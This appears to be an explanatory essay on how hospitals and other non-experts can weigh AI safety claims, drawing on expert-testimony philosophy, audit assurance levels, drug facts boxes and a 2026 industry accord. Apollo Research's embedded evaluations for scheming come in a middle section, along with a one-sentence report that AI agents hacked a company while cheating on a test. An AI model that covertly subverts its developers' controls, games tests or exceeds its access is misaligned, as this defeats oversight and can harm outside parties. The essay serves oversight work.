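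Suppose a reader thinks a model has an 80% chance of being sound, and an evaluator endorses 90% of sound models and 30% of flawed ones. Her endorsement raises the chance to 92%. If a second evaluator with the same error rates runs separate tests and also endorses the model, the chance rises to 97%. If a trade magazine, an investor and a consultancy only repeat the first evaluator's conclusion, it stays at 92%. The consultancy could still add evidence without running its own tests if it read the first evaluator's reasons, thought of objections she had missed, and found that they fail.

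In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about experts who aren't independent doesn't always hold. A follower's opinion could matter if she chose carefully whom to follow. For example, a hospital's safety officer who compares five evaluators' past work and adopts one's view hasn't tested the model again, but her choice is some evidence that the evaluator is good.

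Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because institutions award them to people who have mastered what those institutions consider fundamental. AI evaluation has no widely accepted licence, so readers mostly see doctorates and former employers. These suggest that somebody could run a good test, but even a distinguished biologist is limited by having only four days and a chat window.

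Novices can more easily discover what a source stands to gain from a claim. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have funded studies of their more promising drugs, so bias isn't the only possible explanation. An AI developer wants to sell its model, and a campaign group may raise more money when people are frightened. Goldman is more concerned about biases that a whole field shares, which novices will struggle to detect. AI evaluators, for instance, all benefit if people believe that evaluations work.

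Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence. Only an expert can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether the prediction was right. Similarly, if an evaluator warns that a safeguard is weak and somebody then breaks it in public, a non-specialist can see that the warning was right. Reassuring verdicts about rare flaws seldom get such a clear test. False alarms can be even harder to expose, because if a developer withholds a model after a warning, nobody learns whether it would have done harm.

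### Whether lay people can find the right experts

Anderson (2011) argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that people with a high school education and access to the web can judge which scientists to trust by assessing each scientist's expertise, honesty and willingness to answer criticism. She ranks expertise in eight levels, from laypeople to leaders of the field, and gives much more weight to scientists who regularly publish research in the field. Signs of dishonesty include cherry-picking data and misrepresenting opponents. To illustrate a failure to answer criticism, she describes a person who denies that transitional fossils exist, hears a palaeontologist describe a series of them leading to modern whales, and then repeats the denial. A listener doesn't need to know anything about fossils to tell that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist.

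Anderson also expects honest experts not to mislead people by reporting their beliefs selectively, or by stating beliefs that people are likely to misinterpret without further explanation. A developer that announced "The model was independently tested for safety" after the four-day engagement would struggle to meet this standard, even though the sentence is true.

Anderson's main case is climate change. A reader starting from Wikipedia's article on global warming could quickly find a survey of scientific papers in which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming and none rejected it. A new AI model has no comparable literature, and perhaps only two or three outside teams have examined it. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until trustworthy experts reach a consensus, but a hospital with a purchasing deadline may not be able to wait. Her method works better for broad questions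 about AI safety than for a claim about one model. She also concedes that many Americans don't use their ability to judge experts well, partly because of irresponsible media and social circles divided by party.

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if only experts can recognise other experts in it. This happens when outsiders have no test of expertise they can understand and the field isn't linked to another that has one. Aeronautical engineering is not an island, because anyone can see that planes rarely crash. Particle physics isn't one either, because nuclear engineers rely on it and outsiders can see that reactors work, even though they can't judge the physics directly. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likelier candidates.

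A cognitive island is a subject in which people need some expertise to recognize an expert, so a complete novice can't tell who the experts are. Someone who knows a little can, but he has to rely on his own judgement, so he may pick experts who share his mistakes and then become more confident in those mistakes. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. For example, a person who thinks AI risk is mostly hype may find dismissive experts more sensible, and a person who expects catastrophe may prefer alarmed ones.

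AI safety is only partly closed to outside checking. Outsiders can see some failures for themselves, and evaluators use statistics and computer security methods that people have tested in other settings. But when an expert reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability, outsiders have nothing comparable to look at, and if experts disagree about such a claim, novices may well be unable to tell who is right.

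*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad ways a novice can decide between experts, by assessing the issue or by assessing the experts' reliability. A novice judging a safety claim can also ask how the testers worked. Many of the answers are names, dates and sums of money, which sceptics and enthusiasts can both understand.

### Eight questions for a press release

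Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system to answer patients' questions, and reads this invented press release:

> Corvane today launches Corvane Assist 4. Before launch, independent experts at Brackwell Labs spent two weeks testing the model for misuse risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They found no critical issues.

| Question | Corvane's answer | What the hospital can conclude |
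|---|---|---|
| Who did the check? | Brackwell Labs | It can read Brackwell's earlier reports and ask Brackwell to confirm the claim |
| Who paid? | Missing | Corvane may have paid, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make the result false |
| Which version did they test? | "The model", before launch | Corvane may have changed the model after the test |
| Which risks did they leave out? | Missing; the release names two that they covered | It has no evidence about bad medical advice |
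| How long did it take? | Two weeks | Brackwell had about half of the 20 working days that the AI Evaluator Forum says a test often needs |
| What access did they have? | Missing | Brackwell may have seen only what the safeguards let through |
| What result would have counted as failure? | A "critical issue", undefined | Brackwell may have found faults that somebody classed as less than critical |
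| Who controlled publication? | Missing | Corvane may have been able to suppress a bad result |

A missing answer isn't necessarily a bad sign. *When Life Gives You AI* describes an economic argument, called "unravelling", for treating silence as one. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best ones will do so. Buyers will then think less of the sellers who stay silent, so the best of those will speak up too, and so on until only the worst are silent. The paper adds that this process often remains incomplete in practice. Any short press release leaves things out, so the gaps in Corvane's mean little. If the hospital asks Corvane directly who controlled publication and gets no answer, that is more worrying, because a reply would take one line.

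The hospital can use a range of estimates while it waits. In the earlier examples, a pass from a sensitive test whose result Brackwell was free to publish lowered the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to 1.2%, while the best result from three weak tests lowered it only to 19%. If the hospital considered these two situations equally likely before it saw the result, it should now put the chance at about 11%. A few more details could raise or lower that estimate considerably.

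If this hospital has time for only one question, it should probably ask which risks Brackwell left out. Even an excellent test of whether the system helps people make biological weapons provides no evidence about whether it will tell a patient to take the wrong dose.

The hospital can't learn the test's sensitivity from the eight questions, and would need Brackwell or another specialist to estimate it. But good answers should still make the hospital more confident. For example, if Brackwell has published its own report showing that it tested the final version with and without safeguards and defined failure in advance, the hospital would be wrong to remain as doubtful as before.

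### How people choose with partial information

*When Life Gives You AI* also reports an experiment on how people choose AI systems when they have only some of the relevant information. The researchers gave 330 people 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a patch of skin showed signs of cancer. Each time, they could answer themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones were right 15% of the time.

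Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw accuracy scores from earlier tests. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, so only a low score was conclusive.

The researchers compared people's choices with a Bayesian model of someone who interprets the scores correctly and tries to earn as much as possible. If seven of the ten systems are good, eight have high scores, so a high-scoring system has a 7/8 chance of being good. If only one is good, four have high scores and the chance is 1/4. The researchers assumed that people would be right 55% of the time on their own, so a typical participant should have delegated to a system only when she expected it to be right more often than that.

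| Bad systems out of ten | Expected accuracy of a random system | Expected accuracy of a high-scoring system | Delegations to a bad system, without scores | Delegations to a bad system, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 32.1% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 92.2% | 84.5% |

The scores helped people choose better systems. People who saw them also earned more when three or six systems were bad, though with nine bad systems the gain could have been chance. But seeing the scores didn't noticeably change how often people delegated. Across both groups, people delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, although under the model they should have delegated nearly all of them. When nine were bad, they still delegated about a third, although they should have delegated almost none.

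Another 30 people also faced nine bad systems but had enough information to identify the good one every time. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and missed about five correct answers out of 30 as a result. The researchers suggest that people may have been overconfident in their own judgement or wanted to stay in control.

One accurate but incomplete fact can help people avoid bad products, but even full information may not overcome undeserved distrust. Readers of safety claims have a harder task than these participants, who saw truthful scores and learned after every decision whether the answer was right.

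### Imitation and the problem of checking the checker

The accuracy score became less useful as more bad systems scored highly. The same could happen to the eight questions if many buyers relied on them. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a convincing demeanour, as they do in adversarial courts. If buyers favour tests that last 20 days, a developer can hire one junior tester for 20 days. If they ask for a definition of failure, the developer can choose one so narrow that hardly any model would fail.

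Some signs of careful testing are harder to fake than others. Any developer can write "rigorous testing", but giving an evaluator the right to publish bad results is riskier for a developer with a bad model than for one with a good model. A developer could falsely claim to have given that right, but the evaluator could contradict the claim.

The hospital could also ask an accreditation body whether Brackwell is competent, but it would then need a reason to trust that body, then a reason to trust whoever vouched for it, and so on. Goldman's solution is to start with a few experts whose track records novices can verify and have them vouch for others. That is difficult in AI safety because so few reassuring verdicts are tested in a way novices can see.

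The chain of checks then has to end with an institution that expects to lose more than it gains from a lenient verdict. An insurer that must pay if the system harms patients has a reason to examine Brackwell's work, even if nobody checks the insurer's reasoning. The credit rating agencies showed that having something to lose isn't always enough.

### When it is reasonable to trust a seal

Few people ask eight questions before buying a kettle, and they usually don't need to. If safety law lets inspectors test kettles and order recalls, and injured buyers can sue, manufacturers have strong reasons to make safe kettles. If those protections work, a buyer can reasonably trust a kettle even if she knows nothing about the test behind its safety mark.

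Goldman describes Tyler Burge's view that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. In Goldman's example of such a reason, a man in a parked car with his eyes closed hears someone describe the passing traffic and reasonably believes the description. Then he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. A reader who trusted a safety claim and then learns that the evaluator never saw the version on sale has a similar reason to reconsider.

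*When Life Gives You AI* cites evidence that prominently displayed hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and sent more customers to the better ones, so diners benefited without inspecting any kitchens. Public report cards on healthcare, however, encouraged some providers to select patients by risk. The paper also cautions that most of the evidence comes from products that are relatively easy to regulate and whose quality buyers can judge by using them.

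Legal backing for AI safety claims varies. New York City required bias audits of hiring tools, but the state Comptroller found the enforcement ineffective, so the requirement alone was a weak reason to trust an employer's tool. A reader who sees an unfamiliar seal can first ask what would happen to its issuer if the seal were wrong. If very little would happen, the eight questions are worth asking, at least for an important decision.

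Distrusting every claim also has drawbacks. If the questions took an hour per product, a school with 30 AI products would spend most of a working week on them. It could reject all 30 without asking, but it would lose the useful ones. If enough buyers did the same, developers would have little commercial reason to pay for the six-month examination, because it would attract no more customers than the four-day test.

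## Ways to tie the wording to the testing

If an announcement based on the six-month examination looked different from one based on the four-day test, buyers could reward a developer for paying for the longer one. Even when a developer compares its own models, its wording can hide what the testing involved. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic has candidly explained that by "safer than its predecessor" it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built, but few readers would guess this from the phrase.

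### Grading the audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving every audit of a leading AI developer one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level indicates how sure the auditors can be of their conclusions, favorable or not, so an audit could find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditors get | A conclusion they could draw | What they could still miss |
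|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | In three weeks, they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company conceals |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some access to the system's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, incident records and staff interviews | They reproduced the company's own tests, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems in systems they didn't sample; secret training runs |
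| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself or with the hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independent audit teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

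The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026, it judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might reach AAL-2 by mid-year, but that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

The four-day test would not even reach AAL-1, since the testers used one version through a chat window and couldn't switch off its filters. The six-month review, in which the team read internal records and interviewed staff, would come close to AAL-2. If developers had to print the level beside the word "audited", they could no longer announce the two evaluations in the same words.

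The paper also proposes that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop holding. A company can change a model's behaviour without retraining it, for instance by relaxing a filter or connecting the model to a new tool, which the paper calls "configuration drift". Under this proposal, a developer that made such a change in May could no longer cite an audit of the March set-up. The paper also describes an error called "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's best-behaved product and miss a riskier one.

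The word "audited" can overstate the testing even when a grade is attached. The paper concedes that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, but uses the word because the work provides meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment. That reason supports doing the work more strongly than it supports calling it an audit.

A grade also depends mostly on access, time and effort, and auditors can have plenty of all three but still lack a good test for the flaw they are looking for. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the science as too young for evaluations to certify that a system is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of a test. A hospital could learn little from an AAL-2 audit that used insensitive tests.

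Readers could misunderstand the grades too. "AAL-1" might sound like the top one. People in the traffic-light experiment trusted green products more without knowing how the colour was earned, so a high grade from a careless auditor would probably impress them as well. The paper proposes accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Many of its contributors work for organisations that might carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a professional interest in the scheme. But they also ask AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of auditors and the quality of their audits, which could embarrass the contributors' own organisations.

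### Starting from the claim

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) has the developer state a safety claim before testing starts. Evaluators working inside the company then try to verify or falsify the claim, and they publish what they find. Usually, evaluators run their tests first and somebody else decides how to describe the results. Apollo evaluates AI models for "scheming", which means covertly working against their developers to pursue goals the developers didn't intend.

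Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make in order to continue safely:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
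4. If the model reasoned about doing so, somebody would notice.

In his account of relying on experts, Hardwig assumes that the expert and the layperson believe the same thing. Apollo's design helps make that true by requiring the developer to settle the wording of its claim before anyone knows the result. Readers can then compare the published verdict with the original claim, and if a developer replaced "no tendency to subvert its developers in strong tests" with "safe", they could see that it was making a different claim.

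The third claim covers things that a test of the final version of a model can't check. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught incidents like this one, which arose much earlier in development.

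It is hard to verify that something "never" happens, though. Suppose evaluators read the records of 30,000 internal sessions and find no attempt at subversion. Even if those sessions are a fair and independent sample, by the rule of three the rate could still be up to 1 in 10,000, or 100 attempts in a million sessions. The evaluators must also be able to recognise an attempt, so the third claim depends partly on the fourth. A single example would disprove the claim, but if they find none, they can honestly report only how thoroughly they searched.

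Apollo Research is now trying out the design. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced on 16 November that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months on questions matching the four claims. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

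Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find it in the logs, the public will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has selected, though it can suggest names, and that its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

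The bigger weakness of any claim-based design is that somebody has to choose the claims. A developer could invite evaluators to test only the claims it feels surest of and never state the others. OpenAI signed agreements with three other evaluators at the same time, and Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He welcomes the voluntary pilots but argues they fall far short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. "Embedded evaluator" is therefore becoming another phrase that covers very different amounts of access. Transluce, for example, has a six-week engagement and can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

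### A facts box for a model

Most people will never read an Apollo report. Medicine has had a similar problem with drug trials, so two American physicians, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, developed a "drug facts box," a short table that gives the chance of each benefit and side effect with and without the drug.

In 2009 they and their colleague Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of the box. Some people saw ordinary drug advertisements, and others saw the same advertisements with the box in place of the usual small print. In one trial, 68% of those who saw the box picked the more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of the others. In the trial of preventive drugs, 72% of those who saw the box could correctly state how much a cholesterol drug reduced risk, compared with 9% of the others, most of whom overestimated the benefit.

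Schwartz and Woloshin's 2011 trial is even closer to the problem of safety claims because it concerned what people thought official approval meant. Of nearly 3,000 American adults, 39% wrongly believed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one known only to lower cholesterol and one shown to reduce heart attacks. They also chose between a new heartburn drug and one that had been on sale for eight years. One group got no explanation. Another read a short explanation that lowering cholesterol doesn't always prevent heart attacks and that it takes time to establish whether a new drug is safe. A third group got the same explanation, along with direct advice about which kind of drug to ask for.

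| Choice | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug shown to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| The older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |

The advice made no further difference, so people apparently worked out what to do once they knew what the approval was based on. Even with the explanations, 29% of people still chose the cholesterol drug with the weaker evidence. The choices were also hypothetical, and someone whose heartburn hadn't responded to older drugs might sensibly prefer the new one. Still, a sentence or two about the evidence behind an official word changed how people used it.

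A facts box for an AI model could have the lines below. The entries for the six-month examination include some invented figures.

| | Four-day test | Six-month examination |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | March; the version on sale is from May | The version on sale |
| Risks tested | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons, cyberattacks and three others |
| Main risks not tested | Everything else | Bad medical advice |
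| Dangerous requests answered, safeguards on | 0 of about 300 | 2 of 4,000 |
| Dangerous requests answered, safeguards off | Not tested | 900 of 4,000 |
| Harmless requests refused | Not tested | 3% |
| Known dangerous models the test caught | Not measured | 19 of 20 |
| Who paid, and who controlled publication | The developer; the developer | The developer; the evaluator |
| Other outside tests of this model | Not disclosed | None |

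*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues for reporting results both with and without safeguards. In this example, the model is safe only while its safeguards work, and a buyer who plans to change the safeguards' settings would want to know that. The line on harmless requests follows Anthropic's advice to measure how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. A model that refuses every question about suicide might score well for safety but still fail someone in a crisis.

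The two failures in the six-month column look worse than the four-day test's zero, even though the six-month examination provides far more evidence. Some readers will compare only those two numbers. A box could reduce the problem by printing an upper limit on the failure rate next to each count, but the four-day test has no valid limit because its testers based each request on the previous answer.

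Leading developers already publish some of the information that a box stating the scope of testing would need. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* examined reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it considered among the most detailed. The box would mainly keep press releases from leaving out the scope given in the report. A developer could still fill it in dishonestly, and the line about other tests would be the easiest to fake.

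### Who may say "independent"

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside check, and an independent committee of the board. For the outside check, each company will work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

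The accord does not define "independent". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method, and it leaves the companies to meet and establish standards. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) argues that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of vastly different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality review. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules could bring her business, but anyone can confirm the gap she describes by reading the clause.

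The gap already matters. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says its November pilots fulfil its commitments under the accord. He finds this plausible, though he thinks the pilots break Altman's earlier promise. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator belongs to Accenture, and that Anthropic has run a joint business group with Accenture under a partnership announced in December 2025. The accord's wording doesn't clearly exclude such an evaluator. The companies could take most of a definition from either the evaluators' AEF-1 standard or the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter.

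The accord is itself producing trust. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the next day that it "should give people more confidence" that each lab's technology will work as intended. By then the companies had promised to be checked, but nobody had reported a result.

State legislators have proposed stronger rules. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. A hospital could then at least look up an unfamiliar auditor. But enrolment isn't a test of competence, and the title "state-enrolled auditor" would sound as if the auditor had passed one.

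An early version of another California bill, SB 813, would have gone further by letting the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and by giving developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits over harm. That defence would have made certification much more attractive to developers, including those with the most to fear from a lawsuit. It would also have weakened the threat of lawsuits, which is one of the better reasons to trust a product whose testing one can't assess. The bill would therefore have depended heavily on the attorney general removing lax certifiers.

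Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028. A legal duty to commission an audit prevents developers with weak models from opting out, as they can with a voluntary seal. New York City's bias audits show that such a duty can achieve little if the required audit is narrow or enforcement is poor.

US advertising law already requires evidence for some of these claims without defining any AI terms. Under a 1984 FTC policy statement, a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before advertising it. If the advertisement refers to a particular level of support, with a phrase such as "tests prove", the company must have at least that much support. The FTC also considers how a reasonable customer would understand the whole advertisement, including what it leaves out. So in principle, a true sentence such as "The model was independently tested for safety" could be deceptive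 if reasonable customers took it to mean that the model had passed a broad test.

In its 2012 guidance on environmental marketing, the FTC advises companies to state clearly which benefits a green seal covers, because a seal that doesn't show its basis probably suggests a general environmental benefit. The FTC adds that a company with a third-party certificate must still have evidence for what the certificate conveys. The same advice would suit AI safety seals well.

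But the FTC usually acts after customers have relied on a claim. It settled with Evolv two years after the stabbing at a school that used Evolv's scanner. Substantiation rules also apply only to claims that can be proved or disproved, so a worried developer can switch to "We take safety seriously", which requires no evidence. Enforcing the rules against specific claims might therefore leave readers with less information. Requiring a facts box would avoid that, because a company couldn't escape the rule by being vague.

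### When verification misleads

All of these remedies assume that more checking, or clearer reporting of checks, leads to better-placed trust. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) dispute this for the cryptographic and statistical techniques that computer scientists have been developing to let outsiders verify a specific claim about an AI system without seeing the company's secrets. They argue that these techniques rely on unexamined assumptions to turn a messy governance problem into one that a computer can handle. In their view, the resulting fallacies create loopholes that dishonest developers can exploit, so people trust the process when they shouldn't.

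Suppose a company proves mathematically that a model scored 98% on a safety test. Even if the proof is flawless, the company could have trained the model on the test's answers, or could be selling customers a different model. A journalist told that the score was "cryptographically verified" would probably trust it more than an ordinary test result, and might ask fewer questions about the test.

This criticism applies most directly to AAL-3 and AAL-4, which use cryptographic records. *Frontier AI Auditing* partly anticipates it. Its auditors would also interview staff, and from AAL-2 upwards they would check that the model they examined is the one in use. At AAL-4 they would make unannounced inspections and pay rewards to whistleblowers. Paris and colleagues still support verification, and call for processes that combine technical and non-technical methods. Their objection is strongest against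 a company that offers the mathematical proof alone.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors can't inspect everything a large organisation does, so they inspect its systems of control instead. In his account, organisations respond by producing the records that auditors need. Sometimes these records have little to do with the real work, which carries on as before. In other cases the work changes to suit the audit, and people neglect whatever the auditors don't measure. Either way, the audit can become a ritual that comforts outsiders. When an audit fails, people usually demand more auditing.

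The accord's third layer fits this description uncomfortably well, because it checks whether a company's controls are operating as intended. Suppose a company's only control against chemical weapons is a filter that blocks a list of 50 words. If the filter reliably blocks them, an auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended. The auditor would need permission to assess whether blocking those words is adequate protection.

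Power interprets British institutions rather than measuring them, and his argument doesn't show that auditing has to end this way. In the Gujarat trial, plants polluted less under reformed audits, in which auditors measured the pollution itself instead of the plants' systems of control.

### Naming the checker or describing the check

Thinks Insight & Strategy advised communicators to promote who does the checking over what they check, and this advice has several strengths. People in its focus groups asked for this, and most customers won't read even a short table. People can also act on a name. The BBC exposed Evolv's claim by contacting the agency Evolv had named, which it couldn't have done if Evolv had said only "independently tested". A named evaluator also has a reputation to protect, and so a reason to object when a developer exaggerates its findings.

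The main evidence against the advice comes from the 2011 drug trial. Large minorities misunderstood what FDA approval meant, even though the FDA is about as well known as an evaluator can be. A brief description of the evidence improved people's choices without adding any new information about the FDA. Promoting the evaluator's name alone would also encourage developers to hire a prestigious evaluator for a small job.

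A press release has room for both. If the consultancy in the four-day test were called Hallam Labs, the developer could write, "Hallam Labs spent four days testing the March version for help with chemical weapons and found none. It tested no other risks." That is 22 words instead of seven. Hallam could approve the wording before publication. If a later advertisement shortened it to "tested by Hallam Labs", a reporter could ask Hallam whether it agreed.
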